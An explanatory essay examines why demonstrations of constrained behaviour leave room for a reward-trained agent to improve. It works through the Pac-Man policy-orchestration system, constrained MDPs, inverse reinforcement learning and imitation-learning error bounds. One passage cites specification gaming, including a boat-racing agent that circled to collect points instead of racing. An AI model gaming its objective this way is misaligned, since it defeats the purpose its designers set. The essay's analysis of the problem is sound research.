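# Why Demonstrations Alone Fall Short: Reward, Policy Mixing and Constraints

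## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of a demonstrator, which may be a person or another program. Engineers use it when a behavior is easier to show than to explain. Rules of conduct are a natural case, since most adults can drive considerately but few could write out every rule they follow. However, a recording of a considerate driver captures the driver's skill as well as their manners, and that skill may be unremarkable.

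In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), a group from IBM Research and Carnegie Mellon University, built an agent that learns two policies from different sources. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. The agent learns the constraint policy, $\pi_C$, from demonstrations of behaviour within limits, and the reward policy, $\pi_R$, by trial and error on the task's own score. At every step, a component called the orchestrator picks one of the two to act. The group also asked why, if $\pi_C$ is the safer policy, the agent should not use it for every decision.

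The argument has four parts. First, demonstrators who are good at showing what not to do "may not provide examples of how best to maximize reward". Second, they may be less creative than the agent at mixing the two policies. Third, nobody should have to demonstrate parts of a task that are dangerous, hard to model, or too mundane to justify expensive human time; the agent can learn those parts for itself. Fourth, when an agent switches between separate policies, an observer can see which one it is using at any moment.

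Transparency and cheaper data are good engineering reasons for using an orchestrator, but they don't show whether a learner can outperform its demonstrators. The argument that it can rests on two claims about what demonstrators get wrong. The reward claim is that people who set out to demonstrate constraints give poor examples of earning reward. The creativity claim is that even people who understand both the constraints and the task may miss the best way of combining them. Noothigattu and colleagues base their conclusion on the creativity claim. They argue that an agent that learns when to apply which policy may find blends that satisfy the constraints and earn "higher reward than any of the human demonstrations".

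The reward claim is enough to support the same conclusion, which requires only that the demonstrators' performance could be improved, whatever the reason it falls short. But the two claims call for different remedies. Better demonstrators would solve the problem if the current ones are just poor at the task, but if the creativity claim is true, even the best available people miss something the machine could find.

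The 2019 short version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, states the reward claim slightly more harshly, saying that demonstrators "may not provide good examples of maximizing reward". The 2018 wording allows for demonstrations that are good but not the best. The short version also lists only three of the reasons and presents transparency as a separate advantage.

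Both versions state the two claims with a "may", and neither measures them in people. The group tested the system on the video game Pac-Man, using demonstrations from a program rather than a human. They had trained the program to score well under the constraint, then made it act at random on 3% of its steps. If anything, it plays better than the demonstrators described in the reward claim.

### Films for children, and the two faces of creativity

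A few months later, two of the group, Rossi and Mattei (2018), explained the thinking behind the system in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*. They begin by observing that people rarely act on preference alone. A driver may want to get home as fast as possible, but laws and social norms limit the speed. They wanted machines to work the same way, free to choose how to reach a goal within bounds that someone else sets.

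In that essay, "creative" describes the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and taught them something. But Rossi and Mattei worry about the same freedom when it has no limits, and they list cases of what researchers call specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. One agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of racing. The creativity claim relies on a system's ability to find better blends, but the same ability lets it find loopholes.

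The system builds on a simpler one in which an agent recommends films to children. A parent gives examples of films the children are and aren't allowed to watch. The agent learns one policy from those examples and another from the ratings it receives, and the designer sets a parameter that controls how much weight each policy gets. Rossi and Mattei describe the Pac-Man work as extending this set-up from single choices to long sequences of choices.

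In the film setting, the reward claim is almost trivially true. A parent who marks films as suitable or unsuitable is not trying to pick the most enjoyable one, so the examples contain almost no information about enjoyment. The claim becomes empirical only when the demonstrator must carry out the whole task within the limits, because the recording then includes an attempt to succeed, possibly a good one.

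### A driving lesson, formally

Suppose a machine is learning to drive from a careful instructor. He keeps long gaps, brakes early, stays well under the speed limit and never shows it fast, smooth driving.

At each moment $t$ the machine is in a state $s_t$, which consists of its position and speed, the cars around it, and the weather. It takes an action $a_t$, such as turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, and moves to a new state. If the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, this is a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone else's policy, here the instructor's policy $\pi_E$.

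The reward $r_t$ is a number that the machine receives at each step, say $-1$ for every minute on the road. What it tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. $J_r(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that increase $J_r$ by trial and error. They try actions and adjust the policy based on the rewards that follow.

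The machine could also ignore reward and copy the instructor. Behavioural cloning does this by supervised learning, training the machine to predict the instructor's action in each recorded state. It is the simplest method, but it is brittle. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a small error can take the learner off the instructor's path, where it makes further errors that compound. Even if the machine copied the instructor perfectly, it would drive as slowly as he does.

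Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to purpose. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and then trains a policy on that function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivated it with a driving lesson too. A good driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and the number of lane changes, and the two of them, though competent drivers, doubted that they could write down the right weights. They supposed instead that the expert is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to maximise a weighted sum of known features, $R = w \cdot \phi$, with the weights $w$ unknown. This makes one summary of a policy especially useful, its feature expectations:

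$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_0 + \gamma \phi_1 + \gamma^2 \phi_2 + \cdots], \qquad J_r(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the vector of feature values at step $t$, and $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return, whatever the weights.

In an invented example, each drive is measured by two features, minutes on the road and incidents of following too closely, without discounting. The instructor's totals are (30, 0). A driver who cares only about time gets (20, 4), and a third driver, who is both fast and smooth, gets (22, 0). If the reward is $-1$ per minute, they score $-30$, $-20$ and $-22$. A learner that matches the instructor's feature expectations also scores $-30$. This is roughly what Abbeel and Ng promise, which is performance close to the expert's even if the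 method never recovers the expert's true reward function. The 2018 argument is, in effect, that drivers like the third exist and that a machine can learn to drive like them without having seen one.

IRL alone may have difficulty achieving this. Any weights that penalise minutes make (22, 0) a better journey than (30, 0), so a method that assumes the instructor is nearly optimal must infer that minutes hardly matter. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly warned that IRL may learn the task's own reward poorly from demonstrations meant mainly to show desirable behaviour, and that human error would make this worse. They therefore learned $\pi_R$ separately, from the environment.

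What remains is the constraint, a limit on behaviour that should hold whatever reward it costs. The standard formal home for it is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds to the reward one or more costs $c_i$, each with a ceiling $d_i$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the problem as

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

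where $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the discounted total of cost $c_i$ that the policy runs up on average:

$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[c_{i,0} + \gamma c_{i,1} + \gamma^2 c_{i,2} + \cdots],$$

with $c_{i,t}$ standing for the amount of that cost at step $t$.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses the same formula with a single cost. It warns that the ceiling has to be on the same scale as the discounted total, but many benchmark tasks set it for the undiscounted sum over an episode.

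The formula limits only the average cost, so a single journey can exceed the ceiling. If each incident of close following has a cost of 1 and the ceiling is 0.1 per journey, then, again ignoring discounting, a driver who tailgates once every ten journeys is within the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with limits that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance to the car in front or a maximum torque in a robot's joint, where a single breach can wreck the hardware. If costs are never negative, a ceiling of zero gives a limit that holds at every step, which researchers call a hard constraint. A constraint with a ceiling above zero is called soft.

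Often nobody can write the constraint down. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway, where the proper gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Constraint inference, which they call inverse constrained reinforcement learning, is meant to recover such limits from demonstrations. Many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same driving, so most of these methods assume the reward is known and infer only the constraint.

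Noothigattu and colleagues took a looser approach. They ran ordinary IRL on the constrained demonstrations, so that the learned reward function heavily penalizes the forbidden act, and trained the orchestrator on a weighted average of that function and the task's own reward. Because their system has no ceiling $d_i$, what they call a constraint is only a penalty, and an agent will still commit the forbidden act if the task reward is high enough or the weight on the penalty is low enough.

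The learner should be free to break interface limits, which are restrictions on what the demonstrator could physically do or show. Suppose the instructor's car cannot go faster than 60 km/h. His recordings will then contain no fast driving, for a reason that has nothing to do with safety, but in the recordings this limit can look just like a rule.

### What people do when they demonstrate

Psychology offers some evidence related to the reward claim. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. In one of their two experiments, 58 participants (two more had missing data) moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. They knew which colours were safe and which lost them two points. Participants who only had to do the task took efficient routes. Those who expected someone to learn from watching them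 wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were free, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

The other experiment used a bare grid with three possible goals. Participants who were showing chose the approach that best revealed their goal in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing.

This looks like a small example of the reward claim. People who fully knew the task performed it less efficiently because they were also communicating, and in the coloured grid they communicated which tiles to avoid, which is close to a constraint. But stepping on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the detours lost them time but no points. The experiment did not test whether people would give up reward to make a limit clear.

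Its other finding complicates the inference from poor demonstrations to poor learning. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the reward function better from the people who were showing than from the people who were doing. A recording can therefore be a bad performance and still be very informative about the goal. A learner that cloned the demonstrations would copy the loops, but one that worked out their purpose might not. The experiment provides little evidence about the creativity claim, because it used a small grid where the efficient route was easy to see.

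There is also a case for reproducing the demonstrators' trade-offs rather than improving on them. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), again including Rossi and Mattei, take it as well known that people do not combine goals and constraints rationally, and try to reproduce how they do combine them. Their opening example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. They want machines that can work alongside people, anticipate their decisions and alert them to flaws in their reasoning. An agent that optimises better than people do is unsuited to that purpose.

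The contrast shows that the earlier argument assumes the score measures everything that matters. Without that assumption, a demonstrator's lower score isn't necessarily a shortfall. The slow instructor may be bad at driving fast, or he may be sparing a carsick passenger, whose comfort isn't counted in the reward of $-1$ per minute. In the second case, a machine that beats his score does so by neglecting the passenger's comfort, which he was right to protect.

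### What would have to be true

The argument works only if some policy satisfies every limit, $J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i$, and still earns more reward than the demonstrators do, $J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi_E)$. The 22-minute driver would be an example. If the demonstrators already do as well as the limits allow, neither creativity nor computing power will help. The reward claim and the creativity claim give different reasons to expect a gap in reward, and the size of that gap will vary from task to task.

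To find the better policy, the learner also needs information that the demonstrations lack. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that the agent can get it by observing the task's reward and practising against it. Losing a game of Pac-Man does no harm, but practising on a public road is dangerous, and the car has no correct score to learn from.

Finally, the constraints must still hold when the agent outperforms its demonstrators. A faster driver gets into situations that the slow instructor never recorded, and the gap he kept at 50 km/h does not show what gap is safe at 110. The learner must extrapolate the limit while also trying to go faster. Missing demonstrations are therefore also a reason against relying on reward. If a region is too dangerous for anyone to demonstrate, the agent has no record of what is forbidden there either, and learning from reward in that region removes the demonstrators'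 restraint where a mistake would do the most harm.

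## How did the original Pac-Man system work, and what did it show?

Pac-Man is an arcade game in which a yellow disc eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The maze also contains two capsules. For 40 frames after Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts are "scared", which means they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them. An eaten ghost returns to the centre of the maze and is dangerous again. Noothigattu and colleagues used a teaching version of the game from Berkeley, with 97 dots. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues later reused the same maze, a grid of 20 by 11 cells in which two ghosts follow random paths.

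Eating a dot earns 10 points, eating a scared ghost earns 200, and clearing the maze earns 500. Each step loses the player 1 point, and a player who is caught loses 500 and the game ends. Each ghost can be eaten at most once per capsule, so a player can earn at most 970 points from dots, 800 from eating ghosts four times, and 500 for winning. Clearing the maze takes at least 100 steps, so the maximum score is 2170.

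The group's constraint was that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts. Following this rule lowers the maximum score to 1370, so an agent that plays only for points will break it. The agent is never told the rule and has to learn it from recorded games.

### Two policies from two sources

The reward policy $\pi_R$ comes from Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as it can from then on. The game has too many states for a separate estimate in each, so the group used a weighted sum of features, $Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \psi(s,a)$. The features include whether a move eats a dot, how far away the next dot is, and whether a collision with a scared or an unscared ghost is possible. Each move brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and the agent then adjusts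 its weights:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\, \delta\, \psi_i(s,a).$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between what the move turned out to be worth and what the agent had predicted, and $\alpha$ sets how much each error changes the weights. During training the agent occasionally makes a random move to learn about moves it would otherwise never try. Over 100 test games $\pi_R$ averaged 1675.86 points. Its best score was 2144, which is close to the maximum and far above what is possible without eating ghosts.

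The constraint policy $\pi_C$ starts from 100 demonstration games, played by a program that made 3% of its moves at random. The group had trained this program on the game's full reward plus a penalty of 1000 for eating a ghost. Dice's *How Pac-Man Might Make Artificial Intelligence Even Smarter*, a press account of the project, wrongly attributes the games to human players. The group would have preferred human demonstrations, and they point out that nobody could build such a program in a real application, because writing the penalty requires already knowing the rule.

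The group inferred a reward function from these games using Abbeel and Ng's method. The method adds up how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations, trains a policy on a trial set of feature weights, and compares that policy's totals with the demonstrator's to find better weights. It produces several candidate weightings, and the designer chooses among them based on how the resulting policies behave. The group used four features: dots eaten in a step, ghosts eaten in a step, whether Pac-Man has won, and whether he has lost.

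They first ran the method on 100 games played by $\pi_R$ to see whether it would recover the game's real reward. Only the proportions between the weights matter for behaviour, so the table below shows both sets of learned weights rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 1210, as those of the game's own weights do.

| Event | Game's reward | Learned from $\pi_R$'s games | Learned from the constrained games |
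|---|---|---|---|
| Dot eaten | +10 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Game won | +500 | +122 | +53 |
| Ghost eaten | +200 | +249 | −930 |
| Game lost | −500 | −837 | −225 |

Noothigattu and colleagues call the reward recovered in the check very similar to the original, and almost equivalent in the policies it leads to. The weights themselves are not that close. A win is worth two and a half ghosts in the real game, but only half a ghost in the recovered version. The claim about policies is easier to accept, since an agent that pursues dots and ghosts and avoids dying will play much the same way under either set of weights.

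The weights learned from the constrained games clearly penalize eating ghosts, but they distort the rest of the reward function. For the program that made the demonstrations, eating a ghost carried a net penalty of 800 points, 1.6 times the penalty for losing the game. In the learned weights, it is about four times the penalty for losing. The reward for winning has shrunk to a tenth of its real size, and the penalty for each step is missing because it was not among the four features. The group had warned about this weakness in inverse reinforcement learning. The learned function still rewards eating dots and winning, so it blends the task with the constraint.

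The group then trained $\pi_C$ by reinforcement learning on the constrained weights. Over 100 games, it averaged 1268.52 points and ate three ghosts in total (0.03 per game). The distortions in the weights evidently did little harm, since a small reward for dots and a large penalty for dying are enough for a good score in this game.

One of the four features was ghosts eaten, the forbidden act, so the method only had to find the sign and size of that feature's weight. Without that feature, no choice of weights could have expressed the rule. The group names this as a limitation and suggests deep inverse reinforcement learning, which needs no hand-made features, as a next step.

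### Choosing a policy at every step

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, a learning method named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the basic version, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while playing. In the contextual version, the gambler also sees some information before each pull, and the best machine may depend on it. Here the two machines, or "arms", are $\pi_C$ and $\pi_R$, and pulling one means letting that policy make Pac-Man's next move.

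The context $c$ has two entries, a constant 1 and the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest scared ghost. The method assumes that the average payout of policy $k$ is a weighted sum of the two, $\mu_k \cdot c$, and learns the weights $\mu_k$ by regression on past payouts:

$$B_k = I + \sum c\,c^\top, \qquad f_k = \sum c\, r_k, \qquad \hat\mu_k = B_k^{-1} f_k.$$

The sums run over the steps on which policy $k$ acted, and $r_k$ is the reward at each step. The orchestrator uses Thompson sampling to choose which policy acts next. For each policy, it draws a random weight vector from a bell curve centred on $\hat\mu_k$, then picks the policy whose drawn weights predict the higher reward. The curve is wide when there is little data on a policy and narrows as more comes in. A policy with few trials therefore still gets some turns, but fewer as evidence against it builds up.

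In an ordinary bandit problem the payout is immediate and a choice has no effect on later rounds. In Pac-Man a single move can lead into a trap that closes ten steps later. The group therefore changed the payout to include an estimate of the future:

$$r_{k}(t) = \lambda\left(r^C_t + \gamma V^C(s_{t+1})\right) + (1-\lambda)\left(r^R_t + \gamma V^R(s_{t+1})\right).$$

Here $r^R_t$ is the game's reward for the step and $r^C_t$ is the reward under the learned weights. $V^R(s_{t+1})$ is the expected long-run game reward from the next state under $\pi_R$, and $V^C(s_{t+1})$ is the expected long-run learned reward from that state under $\pi_C$. The user sets $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, to decide how much the constraint counts. The orchestrator should always play $\pi_R$ when $\lambda$ is 0 and always play $\pi_C$ when it is 1.

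The value term $V^R$ assumes that $\pi_R$ makes every later move, and $V^C$ assumes that $\pi_C$ does, but the orchestrator keeps switching between the two policies. As a result, $V^R$ can include points for ghosts that the combined agent will never eat. The group did not prove that its modified bandit finds the best way to switch. Jonckheere, Mignacco and Stoltz (2023) later developed theory for this kind of arrangement, in which a few expert policies guide decisions. They proved bounds on regret, the reward a learner gives up compared with the best available choice, for problems small enough to list every state in a table.

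The narrow context also limits what the orchestrator can learn. The context contains only a constant and one distance, so the predicted payout of each policy is a straight line in that distance, and two straight lines cross at most once. The orchestrator can therefore learn only to play one policy everywhere or to switch at a single distance. It can't learn a rule such as "play $\pi_R$ when one ghost is cornered and the other is far away". Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that a richer context is possible and say they chose this one to bring out a particular behaviour.

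### Three places to combine the two goals

The 2018 paper describes two other ways to build the agent. To combine at the reward stage, the designer adds the learned constraint reward to the game's reward, with a weight like $\lambda$, and trains a single policy on the sum. To combine at the data stage, the designer has $\pi_R$ play many games, pools the recordings with the constrained demonstrations, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for one reward function that explains the whole pool.

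Combining data looks the least promising. If half the recordings come from a player that eats ghosts and half from a player that avoids them, the average recording contains half as many eaten ghosts as $\pi_R$'s games. A learner that matched this average would break the rule by eating some ghosts, and it would play like neither demonstrator.

The reward stage is a serious alternative to the orchestrator because a policy trained on the combined reward can take any action in any state, whereas the orchestrator can only take an action that $\pi_C$ or $\pi_R$ would take. If both would turn left and the best compromise is to turn right, the orchestrator cannot turn right. The best single policy is always at least as good as the best way of switching, measured by the weighted sum of the two rewards, although training may fail to find that policy.

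The group chose the policy stage for its interpretability. If the orchestrator is simple enough, an observer can see which policy it picked and why. The group did not argue that switching would score higher, and neither the 2018 paper nor *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* reports a test against the alternatives. The 2019 version does not mention the alternatives.

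This interpretability is limited, because each of the two policies is still a weighted sum of features, and knowing that $\pi_C$ made a move does not explain why it went left. Neufeld and colleagues object that the system's ethical reasoning is partly implicit and comes without justifications, and they doubt that it would remain transparent with a more complex set of rules. In their own system, the rule is explicit. A theorem prover removes any move that would break it, and an ordinary reward-trained policy chooses among the rest. Over 100 games, this agent averaged 1211.67 points and ate no ghosts. However, this kind of filter requires someone to write the rule down, and the 2018 system was designed for cases where nobody can.

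Other researchers have since worked on the reward in the same game. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) trained agents in a miniature maze with one ghost, under a duty of benevolence that implies a ban on eating the blue ghost. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) add a numerical punishment to the reward whenever the agent breaks a written rule, and try many punishment sizes until training produces a compliant policy. They also warn that if one rule takes absolute priority and some risk of breaking it is unavoidable, the agent may give up on everything else, including the task, to reduce that risk slightly.

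### The tipping point

The main experiment varied $\lambda$. For each value, the group trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it for another 100, recording the average score and the number of ghosts eaten. The agent's behavior changed abruptly, from eating many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or lower to eating almost none when it was above 0.22.

A short calculation comes close to predicting this. Suppose Pac-Man stands next to a scared ghost, and ignore the future for the moment. Eating the ghost earns 200 points in the game and costs 930 under the rescaled constraint weights. The weighted payout is

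$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 200 - \lambda \cdot 930 = 200 - 1130\,\lambda,$$

which falls to zero at $\lambda = 200/1130 \approx 0.18$. The cost of a step is the same whether or not Pac-Man eats the ghost, so it drops out. Below 0.18 the ghost is worth eating and above it the ghost is not.

The calculation also explains why the change is so sudden. Every ghost earns the same 200 points and carries the same penalty, so when one ghost stops being worth eating, they all do. Any method that maximises a weighted sum would show a similar jump here, so the jump is not evidence of a subtle balance between the two goals. If some ghosts were worth 50 points and others 500, the agent would stop eating them one group at a time.

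The predicted value is still too low. For the change to come between 0.215 and 0.22, the penalty for eating a ghost would have to be about 3.6 times the reward, but the penalty of 930 is 4.65 times the reward of 200. Either the penalty was smaller than 930 in practice, or eating a ghost was worth more than 200 points to the orchestrator.

A different scaling of the learned weights could give a smaller penalty. The group says only that it gave them a "similar $L_1$ norm" to the game's own weights, meaning a similar sum of absolute values. If it matched the Euclidean norm instead, the square root of the sum of squares, the ghost penalty would be about 713 and the predicted change would come at 0.219, inside the observed range. However, the paper describes the $L_1$ norm, and one matching number could be a coincidence.

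The difference could also come from how $V^R$ and $V^C$ count future steps. A step that takes Pac-Man towards a scared ghost without reaching it raises $V^R$, because $\pi_R$ would go on to eat the ghost. It barely lowers $V^C$, which assumes $\pi_C$ will take over and turn away. Such steps favour $\pi_R$ and would push the change to a higher $\lambda$, as if a ghost were worth 255 to 262 points. But there is also an opposite effect. If Pac-Man leaves a ghost uneaten now, $\pi_R$ might still eat it on the next step, so waiting lowers $V^R$ by less than it otherwise would. Neither paper gives the discount factor or the values the agent learned, so the size of these effects is unknown.

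Whichever explanation is right, the value 0.22 applies only to this game and this scaling. It is easier to interpret $\lambda$ as setting a penalty in game points. Dividing the weighted payout by $1-\lambda$ converts it to those units and gives a penalty of $930\,\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ for eating a ghost. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is about 103 points, too little to deter an agent that gains 200. At 0.4, the value the group used for its demonstration video, it is 620. An agent maximising the weighted payout would then leave ghosts alone in ordinary play but still eat one to avoid dying, and this remains true until $\lambda$ reaches about one half.

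Finding a safe value of $\lambda$ also took knowledge that the agent's designer is not supposed to have. The group knew that 0.22 was enough because they counted the ghosts Pac-Man ate. If nobody had stated the rule, a designer would not know what to count and would have to rely on the learned reward function to detect violations. The group suggests learning $\lambda$ from demonstrations as future work.

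Above the tipping point, at moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator settled into a simple routine. It played $\pi_R$ until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switched to $\pi_C$ while any ghost was scared, and went back to $\pi_R$ when the effect wore off. According to the group, the agent cannot break the rule when no ghost is scared, so it can safely play for points.

That is nearly true, but Neufeld and colleagues found an exception when they examined violations in their own tests. Pac-Man can reach a capsule and a ghost at the same moment, and he then eats both in a single step. No ghost is scared before that step, so the orchestrator's routine would have $\pi_R$ in control. They also found positions where Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts and every available move risks eating one. $\pi_C$ would be in control by then, but too late to help, and $\pi_R$ may have led Pac-Man there.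 A policy trained to gain reward from scared ghosts can be expected to take a capsule when ghosts are close, and its training doesn't account for another policy taking over a moment later.

### A hundred points of headroom

Checking whether mixing the policies beats the demonstrations requires comparing the orchestrated agent's score with the demonstrator's. Both papers show the orchestrated agent's scores only as a plotted curve, without a stated average, and neither reports the demonstrator's score.

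The missing score would also have shown how much the orchestrator gains or loses against the main alternative, combination at the reward stage. The demonstrator was trained that way, with a hand-written penalty, so its score without the 3% of random moves would have provided the comparison.

Even so, the orchestrator can have improved on $\pi_C$ by at most about 101 points, or 8%. $\pi_C$ alone averaged 1268.52 in the published results, and an agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1370.

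Lost games probably account for most of those 101 points. A lost game brings in at most about 360 points, roughly 1000 fewer than a perfect win, so $\pi_C$ cannot have lost more than ten of its hundred games. Avoiding one loss would have raised its average by about 10 points. The rest would come from clearing the maze in fewer steps, which $\pi_C$'s learned reward did not directly encourage. $\pi_R$ could help with both, since its training included the game's real penalties for dying and wasting time. This is a plausible reason for the combination to beat $\pi_C$, but the possible gain is small, and luck makes it hard to measure. For an agent that loses eight games in a hundred, the standard error of a 100-game average is about 27 points, and for the difference between two such agents it is about 38, so a real improvement of 50 points could easily go unnoticed.

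Later researchers also had difficulty finding a score for the combined agent. When Neufeld and colleagues compared their results with the 2019 system, they used the averages for $\pi_C$ playing alone, which were 1268.5 points and 0.03 ghosts.

The experiments also show that the constraint is easy to satisfy. One agent learned with an algorithm that did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoided both. Without any rule or demonstration of restraint, it ate 0.05 ghosts per game and averaged 1189.4 points. A player who eats no ghosts forgoes up to 800 points, but avoiding them requires no skill beyond what Pac-Man needs to stay alive. A harder constraint would interfere with the task itself, for example by forbidding part of the maze that holds dots.

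The experiment uses the wrong kind of demonstrator to test the reward claim, because that demonstrator had trained on the score from the beginning. A better test would use one that avoids ghosts but otherwise wanders, picking up dots only by chance. $\pi_C$ would then presumably score far below 1370, which would leave the orchestrator substantial room to improve the score.

The creativity claim, that the agent can find better blends, is also poorly supported. Taken literally, it promised a higher reward than any of the demonstrations, so the agent would have to beat the best of 100 recorded games. The best of the 100 games that Neufeld and colleagues' filtered agent played without eating a ghost scored 1350, only 20 points below the ceiling. If the demonstrator ever had a game that good, the agent had almost no room to improve on it. The blend that the orchestrator learned was to guard against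 eating ghosts only when they are edible. Noothigattu and colleagues call this "very intuitive", and a human player would very likely have thought of it too.

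## Why does imitation usually stop at the demonstrators' level, and when does it not?

Noothigattu and colleagues gave their agent a reward policy because they expected demonstrations of restraint to leave points unclaimed. The theory of imitation mostly supports them. For a learner that sees recordings but no rewards, the standard guarantee has the form

$$J_r(\hat\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_E) - \text{error},$$

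where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's. The demonstrator need not be good. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow it to follow any policy at all. A learner that copies a mediocre player can therefore count on being almost as good as a mediocre player, and the guarantee goes no further.

### How large is the error?

For behavioural cloning, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the error bound grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the assumptions. The task lasts $H$ steps (its horizon), and no single step can cost more than one point. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the learner picks a different action with average probability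 $\varepsilon$. Then, without discounting,

$$J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le H^2 \varepsilon.$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a quick way to see where the square comes from. The learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case it is then lost for good, because it has reached states that no recording covers, and it forfeits a point on each of the $H-t+1$ steps that are left. On average it loses

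$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \le \min\{H,\; H^2\varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose a machine copying a driving instructor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error at each step. It never recovers from its first error, and loses one point per step from then on. It loses 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the distance nearly quadruples the loss.

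Most mistakes are less final than that. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proved a smaller bound, $uH\varepsilon$, for cases where the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most $u$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. They designed the DAgger algorithm to keep that rate low. It lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each state it reached, and retrains on all the answers so far. This makes the copy more reliable, but the bound is still relative to the demonstrator's performance. In the worst case, questioning the demonstrator doesn't even improve reliability. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that if the right action can differ for every state and every step, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about $|S|H^2/N$ from $N$ episodes in a world of $|S|$ states, whether or not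 it can question the demonstrator.

Foster and colleagues removed the square for a large class of problems. Their learner chooses, from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which engineers call minimising the log loss. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

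where $n$ is the number of recordings and the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and $R$. The horizon does not appear. With a million candidates, 1000 recordings, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner comes within 0.14 of the demonstrator whether an episode lasts a hundred steps or ten thousand.

The improvement comes from looking at whole episodes. The learner and the demonstrator pass through the same states until their first disagreement, so they earn the same reward in any episode without one. If $p$ is the probability that an episode contains at least one disagreement, the learner falls short by at most $Rp$, and training on the log loss shrinks $p$ in proportion to $\log|\Pi|/n$. For the same reason, the learner can't beat the demonstrator by more than $Rp$, so reducing $p$ limits both how much worse and how much better it can do.

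The new bound requires the set $\Pi$ to contain the demonstrator's policy. If every step can earn a point, then $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. If the learner also needs a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ too, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. When the demonstrator acts partly at random, the error generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

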